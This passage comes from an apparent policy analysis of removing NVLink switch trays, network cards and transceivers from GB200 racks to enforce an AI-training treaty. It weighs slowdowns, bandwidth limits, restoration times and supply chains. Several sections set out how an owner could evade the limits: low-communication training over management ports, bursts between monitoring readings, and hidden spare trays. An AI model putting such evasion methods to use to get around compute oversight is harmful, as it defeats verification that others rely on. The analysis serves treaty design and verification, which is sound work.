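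The stripped rack also has no NVLink to forward tokens between neighbouring GPUs, so a token going to eight specialists might have to cross the network eight times instead of four. That could halve the speed again, for a total slowdown of about six times.

A careful developer might do better than this. The links through the CPUs could do some of the forwarding, and each GB200 GPU has more memory than an H800, so each copy of the model needs to be split across fewer GPUs. A developer without DeepSeek's engineering skill might do worse.

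Few direct measurements exist, but one comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes training a mixture-of-experts model on GB200 racks. The software had been splitting some groups of experts across racks without anyone noticing, so their traffic used InfiniBand instead of the faster NVLink. Keeping each group inside one rack raised overall training speed by 20%. Removing the switch trays would slow training more than this placement error did, because it would push every group onto the slower network.

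The penalty also depends on how fast the slower network is. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) used a test cluster with only eight GPUs in each NVLink network, so any larger group had to use InfiniBand. The cluster had 800-gigabit network cards, twice as fast as DeepSeek's, and the paper warns that methods can perform better on such a well-equipped network than they would elsewhere. An owner who expected to lose the switch trays could prepare by buying faster network cards.

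A slowdown of three to six times would inconvenience a large company but wouldn't stop a government. Anyone with 60,000 stripped GPUs would still have the equivalent of 10,000 to 20,000 intact ones, all able to work on one model. Scher and Thiergart want interconnect limits to slow training about 100-fold.

### Isolating the racks

Removing the scale-out network instead cuts each rack off from the others but leaves its 72 GPUs connected by NVLink at full speed. At 1,048 trillion operations per second each, they would take about a day and a half to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft treaty starts to require approval and monitoring. They would reach 10^24 in five months, and repeating the whole DeepSeek-V3 run would take about a year and a half. The model should fit, because the rack's GPUs have about 13 terabytes of memory in total.

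Isolating racks from each other prevents much larger runs, because a run of 10^26 operations would take one rack more than 40 years. The owner of 1,000 isolated racks could train 1,000 separate models, but couldn't use ordinary methods to train one much larger model across all of them.

This only works if inspectors also deal with the storage network. Ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for each copy of Llama. The BlueField cards in a single tray might carry 120, so the owner of a rack with 18 trays could reroute the gradients through the rack's cards with very little slowdown.

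Removing both networks shrinks the island to one tray. Its four GPUs would need about 7.6 years to reach 10^24 operations if they kept their normal speed, which is an optimistic assumption because they could communicate only through the CPUs. A tray also has too little memory to train a very large model. Its GPUs have about 740 gigabytes, less than Llama's parameters take up at 16-bit precision, and training needs several times as much memory as the parameters alone.

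### How slow do the remaining links have to be?

Even a fully stripped tray needs some outside connection to be usable. Scher and Thiergart worked out how slow that connection should be, using Llama and a pod of 128 H100s as an example.

Ordinary training requires sending 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. For ordinary inference, scaling Meta's figure of about 5,000 tokens per second for reading prompts on 16 GPUs up to 128 GPUs gives about 40,000 tokens per second. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can be sent as 17 bits, for a total of 85 kilobytes per second. Writing answers is slower than reading prompts and needs even less bandwidth. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

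But a cheater would probably use a method that needs less communication, such as DiLoCo, in which each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the copies average their changes. Researchers had tested this on models of up to about a billion parameters, and Scher and Thiergart concluded that the copies could probably synchronise 100 times less often. Other researchers had compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the results. Together, the two savings reduce the required bandwidth by a factor of about 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would make even this disguised training about 100 times slower.

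They acknowledge that multiplying the savings is imprecise. The compression result came from fine-tuning an already trained model and might not carry over to training from scratch. If it doesn't, the limit is stricter than necessary. But the limit leaves little margin if compression methods improve. After the 10,000-fold reduction, disguised training needs only about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, and the desired slowdown takes up a factor of 100 of that.

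Faster hardware has also increased the bandwidth that inference needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, at two bytes per token. A 72-GPU rack would then need about 1.4 megabytes per second, more than ten times the proposed limit. Compression could bring this under the limit, since Scher and Thiergart think each token might shrink to less than one bit. Otherwise, the limit would have to vary with the hardware.

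The table compares these requirements with the links in a GB200 rack. All figures are for one direction.

| Traffic, link or limit | Data per second |
|---|---|
| NVLink, one GPU | 900 GB |
| Ordinary training, one copy of Llama | 131 GB |
| Storage cards, one tray | up to about 120 GB |
| Compute network card, one GPU | 50 GB |
| Management port, one tray | 125 MB |
| Low-communication training, one copy of Llama | 13.1 MB |
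| Inference, 72-GPU rack, by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's assumptions | 1.4 MB |
| Limit proposed by Scher and Thiergart | 125 KB |
| Inference, 128 H100s | 85 KB |

Even the management port has nearly ten times the bandwidth a disguised Llama run would need for each copy. If an owner could send GPU traffic through the controller behind that port at full speed, a stripped tray would have two ways to join a larger run.

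One option is to train a smaller model. A tray has enough GPU memory to train perhaps 40 or 50 billion parameters. The gradients for 50 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which would cross a management port in about 13 minutes. That delay is tolerable if the trays synchronise only once every 100 steps, especially with some compression. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days.

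The other way is to build a long pipeline across many trays. Scher and Thiergart considered this for pods of 128 GPUs, with a model designed to pass on only 5,000 numbers per token. At 1 megabit per second, the pipeline could handle 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the cheater compressed the data 100-fold. They judged this far too slow, since Llama's training ran at 2.6 million tokens per second. But a management port is a thousand times faster, so by the same formula and with the same compression, it would allow 1.25 million tokens per second, about half of Llama's rate. This is an upper bound, because four GPUs per port couldn't compute nearly as fast as 128, but the link would no longer be what stops the run.

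Inspectors would therefore need to slow the management ports to about 1 megabit per second, or make sure the ports can't carry data to and from the GPUs.

### Tests on real hardware

The prototype that Sarbakysh and Moskvin published in July 2026 tests some of this reasoning on real machines, though only on two small servers joined by 100-gigabit Ethernet. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, more than in their simpler demonstration, while text inference again stayed around 10 kilobytes.

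They also tested image and video generation, which might be expected to exceed a bandwidth limit. Video needed little bandwidth because the GPUs took so long to make each clip that they rarely had anything to send. Images produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second, which is below the hard limit of 1 megabyte per second they suggest but more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit.

Then they tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, synchronising only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, but occasional spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second easily triggered their alarm, which was set at 1 megabyte per second.

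However, detecting a training run isn't the same as slowing it down, and removing parts from a rack doesn't add a way to detect one. Moving those 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours at 1 megabyte per second, but 13 minutes over one gigabit management port. The experiment supports a strict physical limit on bandwidth, but it doesn't show that a rack with gigabit links is safe without monitoring.

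Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other weaknesses in the prototype. The models were small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, and they tried only a basic version of DiLoCo. The monitoring software took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send bursts between readings without setting off an alarm until the traffic exceeded a separate cap of 2 gigabytes per hour. The prototype also didn't cover management networks, which matter most for a stripped rack.

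### Newer ways of training

Methods like DiLoCo reduce the traffic between copies of a model but not the traffic within a copy, so they help somebody with isolated racks much more than somebody with isolated trays. A rack with its NVLink intact can hold a copy of DeepSeek-V3. The gradients total about 1.3 terabytes, which 18 management ports together could move in about ten minutes. If the racks synchronised once every 100 steps, they might spend most of their time computing. That possibility is the strongest reason to remove the switch trays as well as the scale-out network.

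The methods are still improving. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites evidence that DiLoCo can match or beat ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing, although averaging less often makes each combined update worse. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the copies no longer have to agree exactly after each round, so the GPUs spend less time waiting, and the results are comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly the same. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026) examines how much long-haul fibre is needed to train across data centres.

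A large cluster of stripped trays would consist of thousands of tiny groups, and it is unclear how well any of these methods would work with so many groups that small. But if the methods keep improving, tightening a throttle will be easier than going back to remove more parts, so it may be wise to remove more than seems necessary at first.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes inference speed as a critical bottleneck for this kind of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that interconnect limits may not stop reinforcement learning, and Scher and Thiergart have a similar worry about developers who spend most of their computing on generating synthetic data.

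Slow links do hinder training when the GPUs that generate attempts need updated versions of the model. Sending all of DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter would take an hour and a half over a management port and about two months at 1 megabit per second. But the switch that Scher and Thiergart propose for loading models would open every 48 hours, and an updated model could come in the same way as a permitted one. A developer could also use LoRA, which trains only a small set of parameters, and send a 1-gigabyte update over a 1-megabit-per-second link in a little over two hours. Because limiting the speed wouldn't prevent this, inspectors would have to check what the owner loads onto the stripped racks.

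## What would removal cost the uses an agreement permits?

Removing the switch trays would barely affect small and medium-sized models, but the largest open models of 2026 would run more slowly and cost more to serve. If the links between racks were removed instead, even the largest models would keep running at full speed, as long as the owner had some way to load them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a rack without its switch trays. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks that compare full racks with ordinary servers, which connect only eight GPUs with NVLink.

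### Why large models run better on a full rack

GPUs running a large model store its parameters and a cache for each conversation in progress, so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. If more GPUs share one copy of the parameters, each has more memory left for caches and can serve more users.

Splitting a model across GPUs requires constant communication between them. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026), a talk from a company that sells optical links, describes a typical layout for a 72-GPU rack. The four GPUs in each tray split the arithmetic, the 18 trays hold different experts, and every tray exchanges tokens with the others at every layer.

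DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, has about 60 layers with experts. Each of these layers needs two exchanges, one in each direction, so the model makes about 120 exchanges each time it processes a token. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, NVLink is fast enough for the GPUs to do useful arithmetic during most of this traffic. The same exchange can take 18 times as long over a 400-gigabit network card, so the GPUs have to wait.

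### Racks compared with eight-GPU servers

In May 2026, SemiAnalysis tested R1 on GB200 racks and on servers with eight B200s, which use nearly the same chip. Either machine can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so the test compared them at equal speeds per user.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 rack: tokens per second per GPU | B200 servers: tokens per second per GPU | GB200 rack: cost per million tokens | B200 servers: cost per million tokens |
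|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | $0.066 | $0.078 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | $0.149 | $0.576 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

At 25 tokens per second, which is faster than people read, the rack produces only 15% more and the cost is the same. At 125 tokens per second, it produces more than four times as much. SemiAnalysis expects commercial chat and reasoning services to run in the range where the rack does best, so a company running them would notice the loss, but a school or hospital that needs a competent chatbot might not.

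The rack's cost advantage varies a lot between models and hardware generations. For Kimi K3, a very large open model, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts GB200 racks and B200 servers within about 13% of each other on cost at three speeds, with the servers cheaper at two of them. On the next generation of hardware, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* finds GB300 racks 70 to 79% cheaper than B300 servers. But SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 54% more per token on a GB300 rack than on the older B200 servers. The wiring can't explain differences this large and inconsistent. Much of the variation probably comes from how well engineers have tuned the software for each combination of model and hardware.

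In MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results, the rack's advantage also depends on how quickly answers must arrive. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the results, which are divided here by the number of GPUs. Without a time limit, R1 produces about 7,300 tokens per second per GPU on both GB200 racks and a B200 server. For Qwen3-VL, a 235-billion-parameter model that also reads images, a GB300 rack handles 16% more queries per GPU than a B300 server when each answer may take 12 seconds, and three times as many when the limit is 1.5 seconds. Small differences mean little because different companies submitted some of these results.

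Nvidia's marketing has much larger numbers. Converge Digest's *Blackwell Ultra Cuts Inference Token Costs by Up to 35x vs. Hopper* (2026) repeats a 35-fold cost reduction from an Nvidia blog post. That figure compares GB300 racks with Hopper, the previous generation of GPUs, so it includes the benefit of both faster chips and the larger NVLink network.

### From eight GPUs to four

Using an eight-GPU server to stand in for a stripped rack overstates what the rack can do. The server's GPUs are connected by full-speed NVLink and have about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total. A stripped GB200 tray has half as many GPUs, about half as much memory and no NVLink.

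Groups of four GPUs can still reach high throughput, though. In SemiAnalysis' test of R1, the GB200 setup with the highest throughput spread the experts over groups of only four GPUs when generating text. It produced 14,659 tokens per second per GPU, at 18 tokens per second for each user. Those four GPUs had NVLink, so how well they would do without it depends on how much of it they needed.

DeepSeek's data sizes allow a rough estimate. In each layer, sending a token to one other GPU and getting the result back takes about 21 kilobytes, or 65 kilobytes for three other GPUs. With three, the total over 60 layers is about 4 megabytes per token. Each GPU that generates text in this setup handles about 14,000 tokens per second, so it would send about 55 gigabytes per second, slightly more than the 50 its network card can carry. Software that drafts several tokens at once would need more bandwidth.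 A stripped tray would therefore probably fall short of the record, but by much less than the 18-fold difference in link speed.

High speeds for individual users would suffer more, because there is less arithmetic to do while the data travels.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. According to *Kimi K3*, written by the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, 92 of the model's 93 layers contain experts.

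The cloud company Lambda says the model's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, with most parameters stored in four bits. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, another such program, reports that the model barely fits into a server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 GB200-generation GPUs. Sixteen GPUs fill four compute trays in an NVL72. Nine could hold the parameters but would have almost no memory left for users, and the model has to divide evenly among the GPUs.

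**All nine switch trays removed.** A single tray has less than half the memory that K3 needs, so each copy has to span several trays and communicate over the network cards. This very probably works, because people already run K3 across separate servers:

- Lambda splits one copy between two eight-GPU servers, with half the layers on each.
- In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports running it on two servers with older H200 chips.
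- Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes a copy on 32 H100s that was answering requests eleven minutes after launch.

The owner would have to change some settings. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends one communication method for NVLink and another for ordinary networks. One of its fast methods for computing the experts doesn't work between servers without NVLink.

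The speed of a stripped rack is harder to predict. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3*, a set of instructions that includes the company's own measurements, lists 20 output tokens per second per GPU for 16 GB200s joined by NVLink, with a typical user getting 56 per second. For 32 H200s in eight-GPU servers, the figures are 3.5 and 40. Some of that gap exists because the H200 is a slower chip, but the gap would be wider if the H200 servers didn't still have NVLink inside them. A several-fold loss of throughput seems plausible.

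If the agreement also removes the network cards and slows the management ports to 1 megabit per second, K3 becomes practically unusable. Even if the owner places successive layers on different trays, at least 7,168 numbers must be sent from one tray to the next for each token. At 16 bits per number, the link could carry fewer than nine tokens per second across all users. The owner might try to run K3 on one tray by keeping some experts in CPU memory, but it would be slow. A smaller model such as R1, which fits into four GPUs at four bits per parameter, would be a better choice.

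Removing seven of the nine switch trays leaves two, which might be enough to serve K3 well. But Nvidia's current software wouldn't use them, so K3 would run as if all nine had been removed. If Nvidia or the owner changed the software, both serving and training would speed up.

Removing only the transceivers hardly affects K3, since a copy fits within the rack and still has full NVLink. The rack can hold four copies on 16 GPUs each, with eight GPUs to spare. It also meets Moonshot's recommendation, reported by Hyperstack, to run K3 on groups of 64 or more closely linked chips. Users can still reach the model through the storage network. The owner can no longer move work quickly between racks, such as when processing prompts in one rack and generating the answers in another.

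### Getting the model into the rack

A rack with almost no outside link can still be used to answer questions, but loading a model onto it takes a very long time. At 1 megabit per second, K3's files would take 144 days to arrive. At 1 megabyte per second, the hard limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, they would take 18 days. A gigabit management port could carry them in three and a half hours, and one 400-gigabit network card could do it in about half a minute.

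Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into this problem in their prototype, where loading a model exceeded the limit. They suggest measuring traffic over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or using a trusted process. In that process, the owner first puts the model on a server that the inspectors trust, and the model goes to the GPUs only after the inspectors confirm that it is allowed.

The trusted process suits stripped racks best, because the other two need a fast link that stays in place. Inspectors could watch a technician connect a temporary cable or install drives that already contain the model. They can easily check a public model by comparing a digital fingerprint of the published files with that of the files on the drives. With a secret model, they would need a fingerprint registered in advance and would have to trust that the registered model was itself permitted.

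These transfers needn't be frequent. The drives in each GB200 tray can hold nine copies of K3, so the owner can restart the model or switch between several approved ones without outside help. If the agreement makes new models rare, a few supervised transfers a year might be enough. Owners who want to fine-tune models regularly would need more transfers, and inspectors would have good reason to examine why.

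### Small models and scientific computing

A model that fits on one GPU needs these links only to receive requests and return answers. The cloud company Nebius tested gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on one GPU and on all 72 GPUs of a GB300 rack. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* lists 14,973 tokens per second for the single GPU. The full rack produced about 1.1 million, or 15,233 per GPU, which is less than 2% more than the single GPU produced.

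The same is true of many image, speech and vision models. In Nvidia's own results, a single B200 makes two images per second with Stable Diffusion XL, or analyses more than a thousand per second with an object detector. Video clips take longer to generate, but total output does not fall. A GB300 rack makes a clip with the model Wan2.2 in 5.8 seconds, compared with 18 seconds on an eight-GPU B300 server, but the server makes slightly more clips per GPU when no one needs a particular clip quickly.

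There is less evidence about scientific computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention weather simulation only as something they didn't test. How much a scientific program would lose depends on how much its calculations rely on one another's results. Screening a million possible drug molecules is a million separate jobs, and a stripped tray could do them almost as fast as an intact one. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and at each time step every GPU needs results from the GPUs handling the neighbouring blocks. Supercomputers usually carry this traffic over a scale-out network, so removing the switch trays should do limited harm. Removing the network cards would confine the simulation to one rack, or to one tray if the switch trays are missing too.

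Large scientific simulations and large AI models depend on different parts of the rack. Data volume could also be a problem for science, since a simulation can produce terabytes of results and a 1-megabit-per-second link would take about three months to send each terabyte. Inspectors could also supervise transfers of results, but checking that a file contains weather data and not gradients is harder than checking a published model.

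### Choosing parts to suit the aim

Negotiators who mainly want to keep AI services running should cut the links between racks and leave NVLink in place, but one rack could still train a fairly large model in a few months. Preventing that means removing the switch trays too, and giving up models the size of K3 on those racks. Removing only the switch trays is a poor choice for most agreements, because it makes the largest models more expensive to serve and still lets the owner combine thousands of GPUs for training.

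The table assumes that inspectors also deal with the leftover links described earlier, except where it lists them as remaining.

| Parts removed | Training blocked | Inference kept | Other uses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine switch trays | None outright; large runs take perhaps three to six times as long | Small and medium models nearly in full; K3 at reduced speed over the network cards | Nearly all, including simulations across many racks |
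| Seven of nine switch trays | The same with current software; less if new software uses the remaining two | The same with current software | The same |
| Transceivers of the compute network | Runs much larger than one rack can manage, until somebody plugs in copper cables or new transceivers | Nearly all, including K3 | Independent jobs; simulations that fit in one rack |
| ConnectX cards, with the storage and management links slowed | Runs much larger than one rack can manage | Nearly all, including K3, with supervised loading | Independent jobs and one-rack simulations that need little data from outside |
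| All switch trays and network cards, with the management ports slowed | Nearly all large runs | Models that fit in one tray, with supervised loading | Independent jobs on one to four GPUs that need little data from outside |

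## How quickly could the owner put the parts back?

If every part were still in the building, 100 technicians would probably need about two weeks to refit the switch trays of 1,000 racks, or seven to eight weeks if they had to refit the network cards too. They would have a useful training cluster much sooner, because the first racks they finished could be used while they refitted the rest. If the parts were gone, extra technicians would hardly help, and restoration would take as long as finding or making replacements.

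These estimates depend on assumed working times. Lenovo's instructions list the steps and tools for each job but not how long it takes.

### Refitting each part

Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* describes roughly the reverse of the removal procedure. A tray in storage contains pressurised nitrogen instead of coolant, so the technician first vents the nitrogen and pumps in coolant, then slides the tray into the rack. A large crew would need many lifting machines, pumps and sets of cooling fittings, but most of these are ordinary commercial products.

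The copper spine takes much longer. Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* tells technicians to take out all 27 compute and switch trays, disconnect the power and undo 54 screws before pulling out the first cartridge. To put the spine back, technicians following Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack* inspect every connector, slide in the cartridges (apparently four per rack), tighten the 54 screws to a set torque and reinstall all 27 trays. Lenovo recommends that two people lift each cartridge because of its weight. An owner who had been using the stripped rack would have to shut it down completely to do this work.

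Transceivers are the quickest to restore because a technician only has to push in each module and reconnect its fibre. If the fibre has also been removed, the job takes longer. *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a blog post by the installation company Introl, gives a time of 2.8 hours per rack for two experienced people with ready-made cables, and 7.5 hours if they make the cables on site.

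The network cards are harder to reach. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) describes them as small boards plugged in on top of the board that holds the GPUs, with cables running to the sockets at the front. A technician would have to remove and open each compute tray to refit them. The same paper describes a single cold plate (a metal block with coolant flowing through it) covering the GPUs, CPUs and network chips, but according to Nvidia's documentation, fans cool the network parts. Where the cold plate is shared, refitting the cards would disturb the GPUs' cooling. An upper limit for refitting the cards in one tray is the time needed to assemble a whole GB300 compute tray, which is about 100 minutes according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

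Then the rack needs testing. After someone replaces a compute tray, Nvidia's recovery software updates the inventory, installs matching firmware and runs validation tests before it returns the tray to service. Switch trays presumably need similar steps. The server maker ASUS also checks that NVLink reaches its rated speed across the whole rack.

An owner in a hurry could run fewer tests. When the cloud company Crusoe upgrades a machine, it repeats only the tests relevant to what has changed. *Six hours off the truck*, an article in the news digest Mentat, reports that CoreWeave, another cloud company, took its first Vera Rubin rack from delivery to passing Nvidia's diagnostics in about six and a half hours. It also mentions a 147-hour stress test that a rack must pass before it runs customers' work. A government racing to train a model might skip that test and accept some crashes.

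### Bent pins and bad links

The first GB200 racks were hard to get working. Suppliers spent several months on overheating, coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, according to *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a May 2025 Financial Times report. In August 2025, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that the copper spine was still unreliable even after long testing, and that operators complained of poor tools for tracing its faults.

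Restoration should go better than this, because the owner would be reassembling racks that had already worked, with mature software and experienced staff. CoreWeave had a later generation, the GB300, running "in a matter of weeks", according to its *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production*.

But the connectors are delicate. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, warns that loading a tray into a GB200 rack too hastily can bend a pin, which takes the whole rack out of service for repair. Each switch tray has four rear connectors with 144 wire pairs each, so refitting nine trays means reconnecting 5,184 pairs.

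Nobody seems to have published how often inserting a tray causes a fault, but even a low rate would affect many racks. If 1% of insertions cause a fault, refitting nine trays in each of 1,000 racks would leave about 90 racks with at least one fault. At 5%, the figure would be about 370. Refitting the spine requires 27 insertions per rack, so at a 5% failure rate only about a quarter of the racks would work at the first attempt. Some repairs would require taking the spine out again.

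Ordinary repairs also involve a lot of waiting. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), a paper about a large cloud operator's own network card, reports that the slowest tenth of repairs took more than 188 hours, and that repairs of other vendors' cards took longer. Hardly any of that time can be hands-on work. A government restoring its racks in an emergency would work faster, but some faults would still be hard to fix.

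### An estimate for 1,000 racks

A thousand GB200 racks contain 9,000 switch trays, about 4,000 cable cartridges, 72,000 ConnectX cards and 36,000 BlueField cards. The compute network has 72,000 transceivers at the racks' end and more at the switches they connect to. The estimate below assumes that:

- all the parts are in the building and the rest of the data centre's network still works
- two people take half an hour to prepare and install a switch tray, which is one technician-hour
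- starting and testing each rack takes another three technician-hours
- refitting the network cards takes one person 100 minutes per compute tray, including taking the tray out and putting it back
- reaching the spine takes one technician-hour per compute tray, and fitting the cartridges takes four per rack
- plugging in a transceiver at the rack takes one minute
- each technician works eight hours a day

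| Parts to put back | Technician-hours | 20 technicians | 100 technicians | 500 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 1,200 | 8 days | 1.5 days | under 3 hours |
| Switch trays | 12,000 | 75 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| Switch trays and copper spine | 34,000 | 213 days | 43 days | 9 days |
| Switch trays and network cards | 42,000 | 263 days | 53 days | 11 days |

The network cards take more labour to reinstall than the switch trays, because the owner has to open the compute trays, and there are twice as many of those as switch trays. Removing the cards also takes more labour for the same reason.

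These totals overstate the delay for an owner who only wants to train one model. If both switch trays and network cards had to be refitted, 100 technicians would finish about 19 racks a day. After a week they would have 133 racks with about 9,600 GPUs, enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's whole training run in under five days. An agreement should therefore measure restoration time up to the first dangerous training run rather than until every rack is restored.

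The working time per tray is a guess, but it matters less than the size of the crew. If each switch tray took half a technician-hour, 100 people could refit all the switch trays in 9 days instead of 15. At three hours per tray, they would need 38 days. Increasing the crew from 20 technicians to 500 would cut the time from 75 days to 3. Finding 500 might be difficult at first, since Lenovo reserves this work for certified technicians and Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* gives customers replacement procedures for power supplies and drives but not for switch trays. However, a government planning to leave an agreement could train people in advance and have them practise on a few intact racks.

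The most important assumption is that the parts are in the building. An owner with only 900 switch trays can restore at most 100 racks, at nine trays per rack, however many technicians are available.

Newer racks would probably be quicker to restore. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more*, Nvidia's chief executive says operators can pull a switch tray out of a running Vera Rubin rack and "keep on going". An owner might therefore be able to restore these racks one tray at a time while they kept serving users.

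### Parts that already exist

If the parties destroy all 9,000 switch trays from those 1,000 racks, the owner could still look for replacements without manufacturing any. It could look among trays it failed to declare, spares for other racks, and intact racks outside the agreement. It could also look in broken racks, since a rack with a damaged spine or dead GPUs may still contain nine good switch trays.

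Owners have legitimate reasons to keep spares. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the NVLink faults in one developer's training runs to switch failures. As long as an agreement lets some racks run intact, their operators will need replacement switch trays. If it requires every rack to be stripped, spare trays would have little use except to restore racks.

The owner could restore a lot of training capacity with a small hidden stock of parts. The table shows how many racks the owner could restore and how long training runs of two sizes would take on them. We assume that the owner has also kept enough network cards and each GPU trains at its normal speed of 1,048 trillion operations per second.

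| Hidden switch trays, as a share of the 9,000 | Racks restored | GPUs | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (1%) | 10 | 720 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 450 (5%) | 50 | 3,600 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,800 (20%) | 200 | 14,400 | 18 hours | 11 weeks |

Even 1% is enough to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about two weeks. It isn't enough for a run a hundred times larger, so some error in the count is acceptable if the agreement is mainly meant to prevent the very largest runs.

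The spares could also come from a much bigger fleet. If a country hypothetically had 50,000 racks, undeclared spares equal to 2% of its switch trays could restore all 1,000 racks in this example. There seems to be no reliable public count of racks shipped in 2026, but CoreWeave reports using 8,192 GPUs, about 114 racks' worth, for a 2026 benchmark of GB300 racks. That cluster alone would have about 1,000 switch trays.

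Inspectors would therefore need production and repair records for switch trays as well as racks. The records would have to cover trays returned to the factory for repair, trays sold separately, and racks that owners have scrapped. Some of this information already exists, because Nvidia's support team manages serial numbers and inventory for its customers' installations.

Another version of the rack could confuse the count because it spreads 72 GPUs over two cabinets and has 36 switch chips instead of 18. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected most buyers to choose this version. Half of each chip's capacity goes to cables at the front that link the two cabinets, so its switch trays probably wouldn't work in an ordinary NVL72 without rewiring, though the chips might still be worth salvaging.

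### What to do with the removed parts

**Destroying the removed parts** gives the longest delay and costs much less than destroying the racks. Patel and Nishball put a GB200 rack at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items, so 1,000 racks with those items cost $3.9 billion. Patel and colleagues estimated about $850, before Nvidia's mark-up, for a transceiver four times as fast as those in the racks. Even at that price, 72,000 replacements would cost about $61 million, less than 2% of the $3.9 billion. Destroying transceivers therefore does little to stop an owner who can buy more. Destroying switch trays should do more, depending on who else can make them.

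**Storing the parts under joint seal** keeps them available if the parties later decide that large training runs are safe. But a broken seal only shows that somebody has opened the store. If the warehouse is on the owner's territory, a government that leaves the agreement can send lorries to collect the parts. The 9,000 trays might fill a few dozen lorries, so even a warehouse on the other side of the country would add only a day or two to the time needed to put them back.

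**Shipping the parts to a third country** is a stronger form of storage, because the owner would need the host's permission to get them back. The host would have to be willing to refuse a great power, perhaps for years. It should also have few compatible racks of its own, or the shipment would supply it with spares. The United States and China shouldn't hold each other's trays, because each would receive thousands of working parts that fit its own racks.

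The parties could also combine these options, for example by storing the trays abroad for two years and destroying them if both sides then agree to extend the deal. Whatever they choose, it makes sense to move the parts out of the data centre the day they come out of the racks, because leaving them on pallets in the next room would waste most of the effort of removing them.

### Is it good that the owner can reverse it?

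Scher and Thiergart see easy reversal as both a benefit and a weakness. For limits that have to last decades, they want something more permanent than a change of networking equipment. They point out that controls built into today's chips might not work for that long either, because a determined country could build its own unregulated chips in that time.

Destroyed GPUs take far longer to replace. For 1,000 racks, a country would have to manufacture or buy 72,000 of them. If it lost only the switch trays, it would need 18,000 switch chips and the trays to hold them, but it would still have working GPUs.

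How much a short restoration time matters also depends on how quickly the other country can restore its own racks. If both can do it in two weeks, the one that breaks the agreement first gains only a brief lead, provided the other notices at once. That should discourage cheating, but fast restoration could also make a crisis worse, since each government might start refitting trays because it suspects the other already has.

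Destroying the parts means an honest party would take longer to restore its racks, but it also makes hidden spares more valuable. If the parts are stored, a country that has secretly kept 5% of its switch trays gains little by leaving the agreement, because its rival can retrieve all of its own trays. If the parts are destroyed, the same country has 50 working racks and its rival has none until manufacturers make more trays. The parties should therefore agree on a credible count of spare trays before they destroy any.

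## Could other suppliers provide replacement parts?

Nvidia is the only known maker of a switch for a GB200 rack's NVLink network. An owner who had given up every switch tray would need either Nvidia's help or a copy of the switch, which would probably take years to develop. The copper cartridges are easier to replace, because several companies make cables and connectors of this kind. Transceivers are ordinary commercial goods, and some of the largest makers are Chinese.

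Wiring the GPUs directly to one another may get around the missing switches. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a GB200 rack, and someone should run one before a treaty relies on removing switch trays.

### Copying the switch chip

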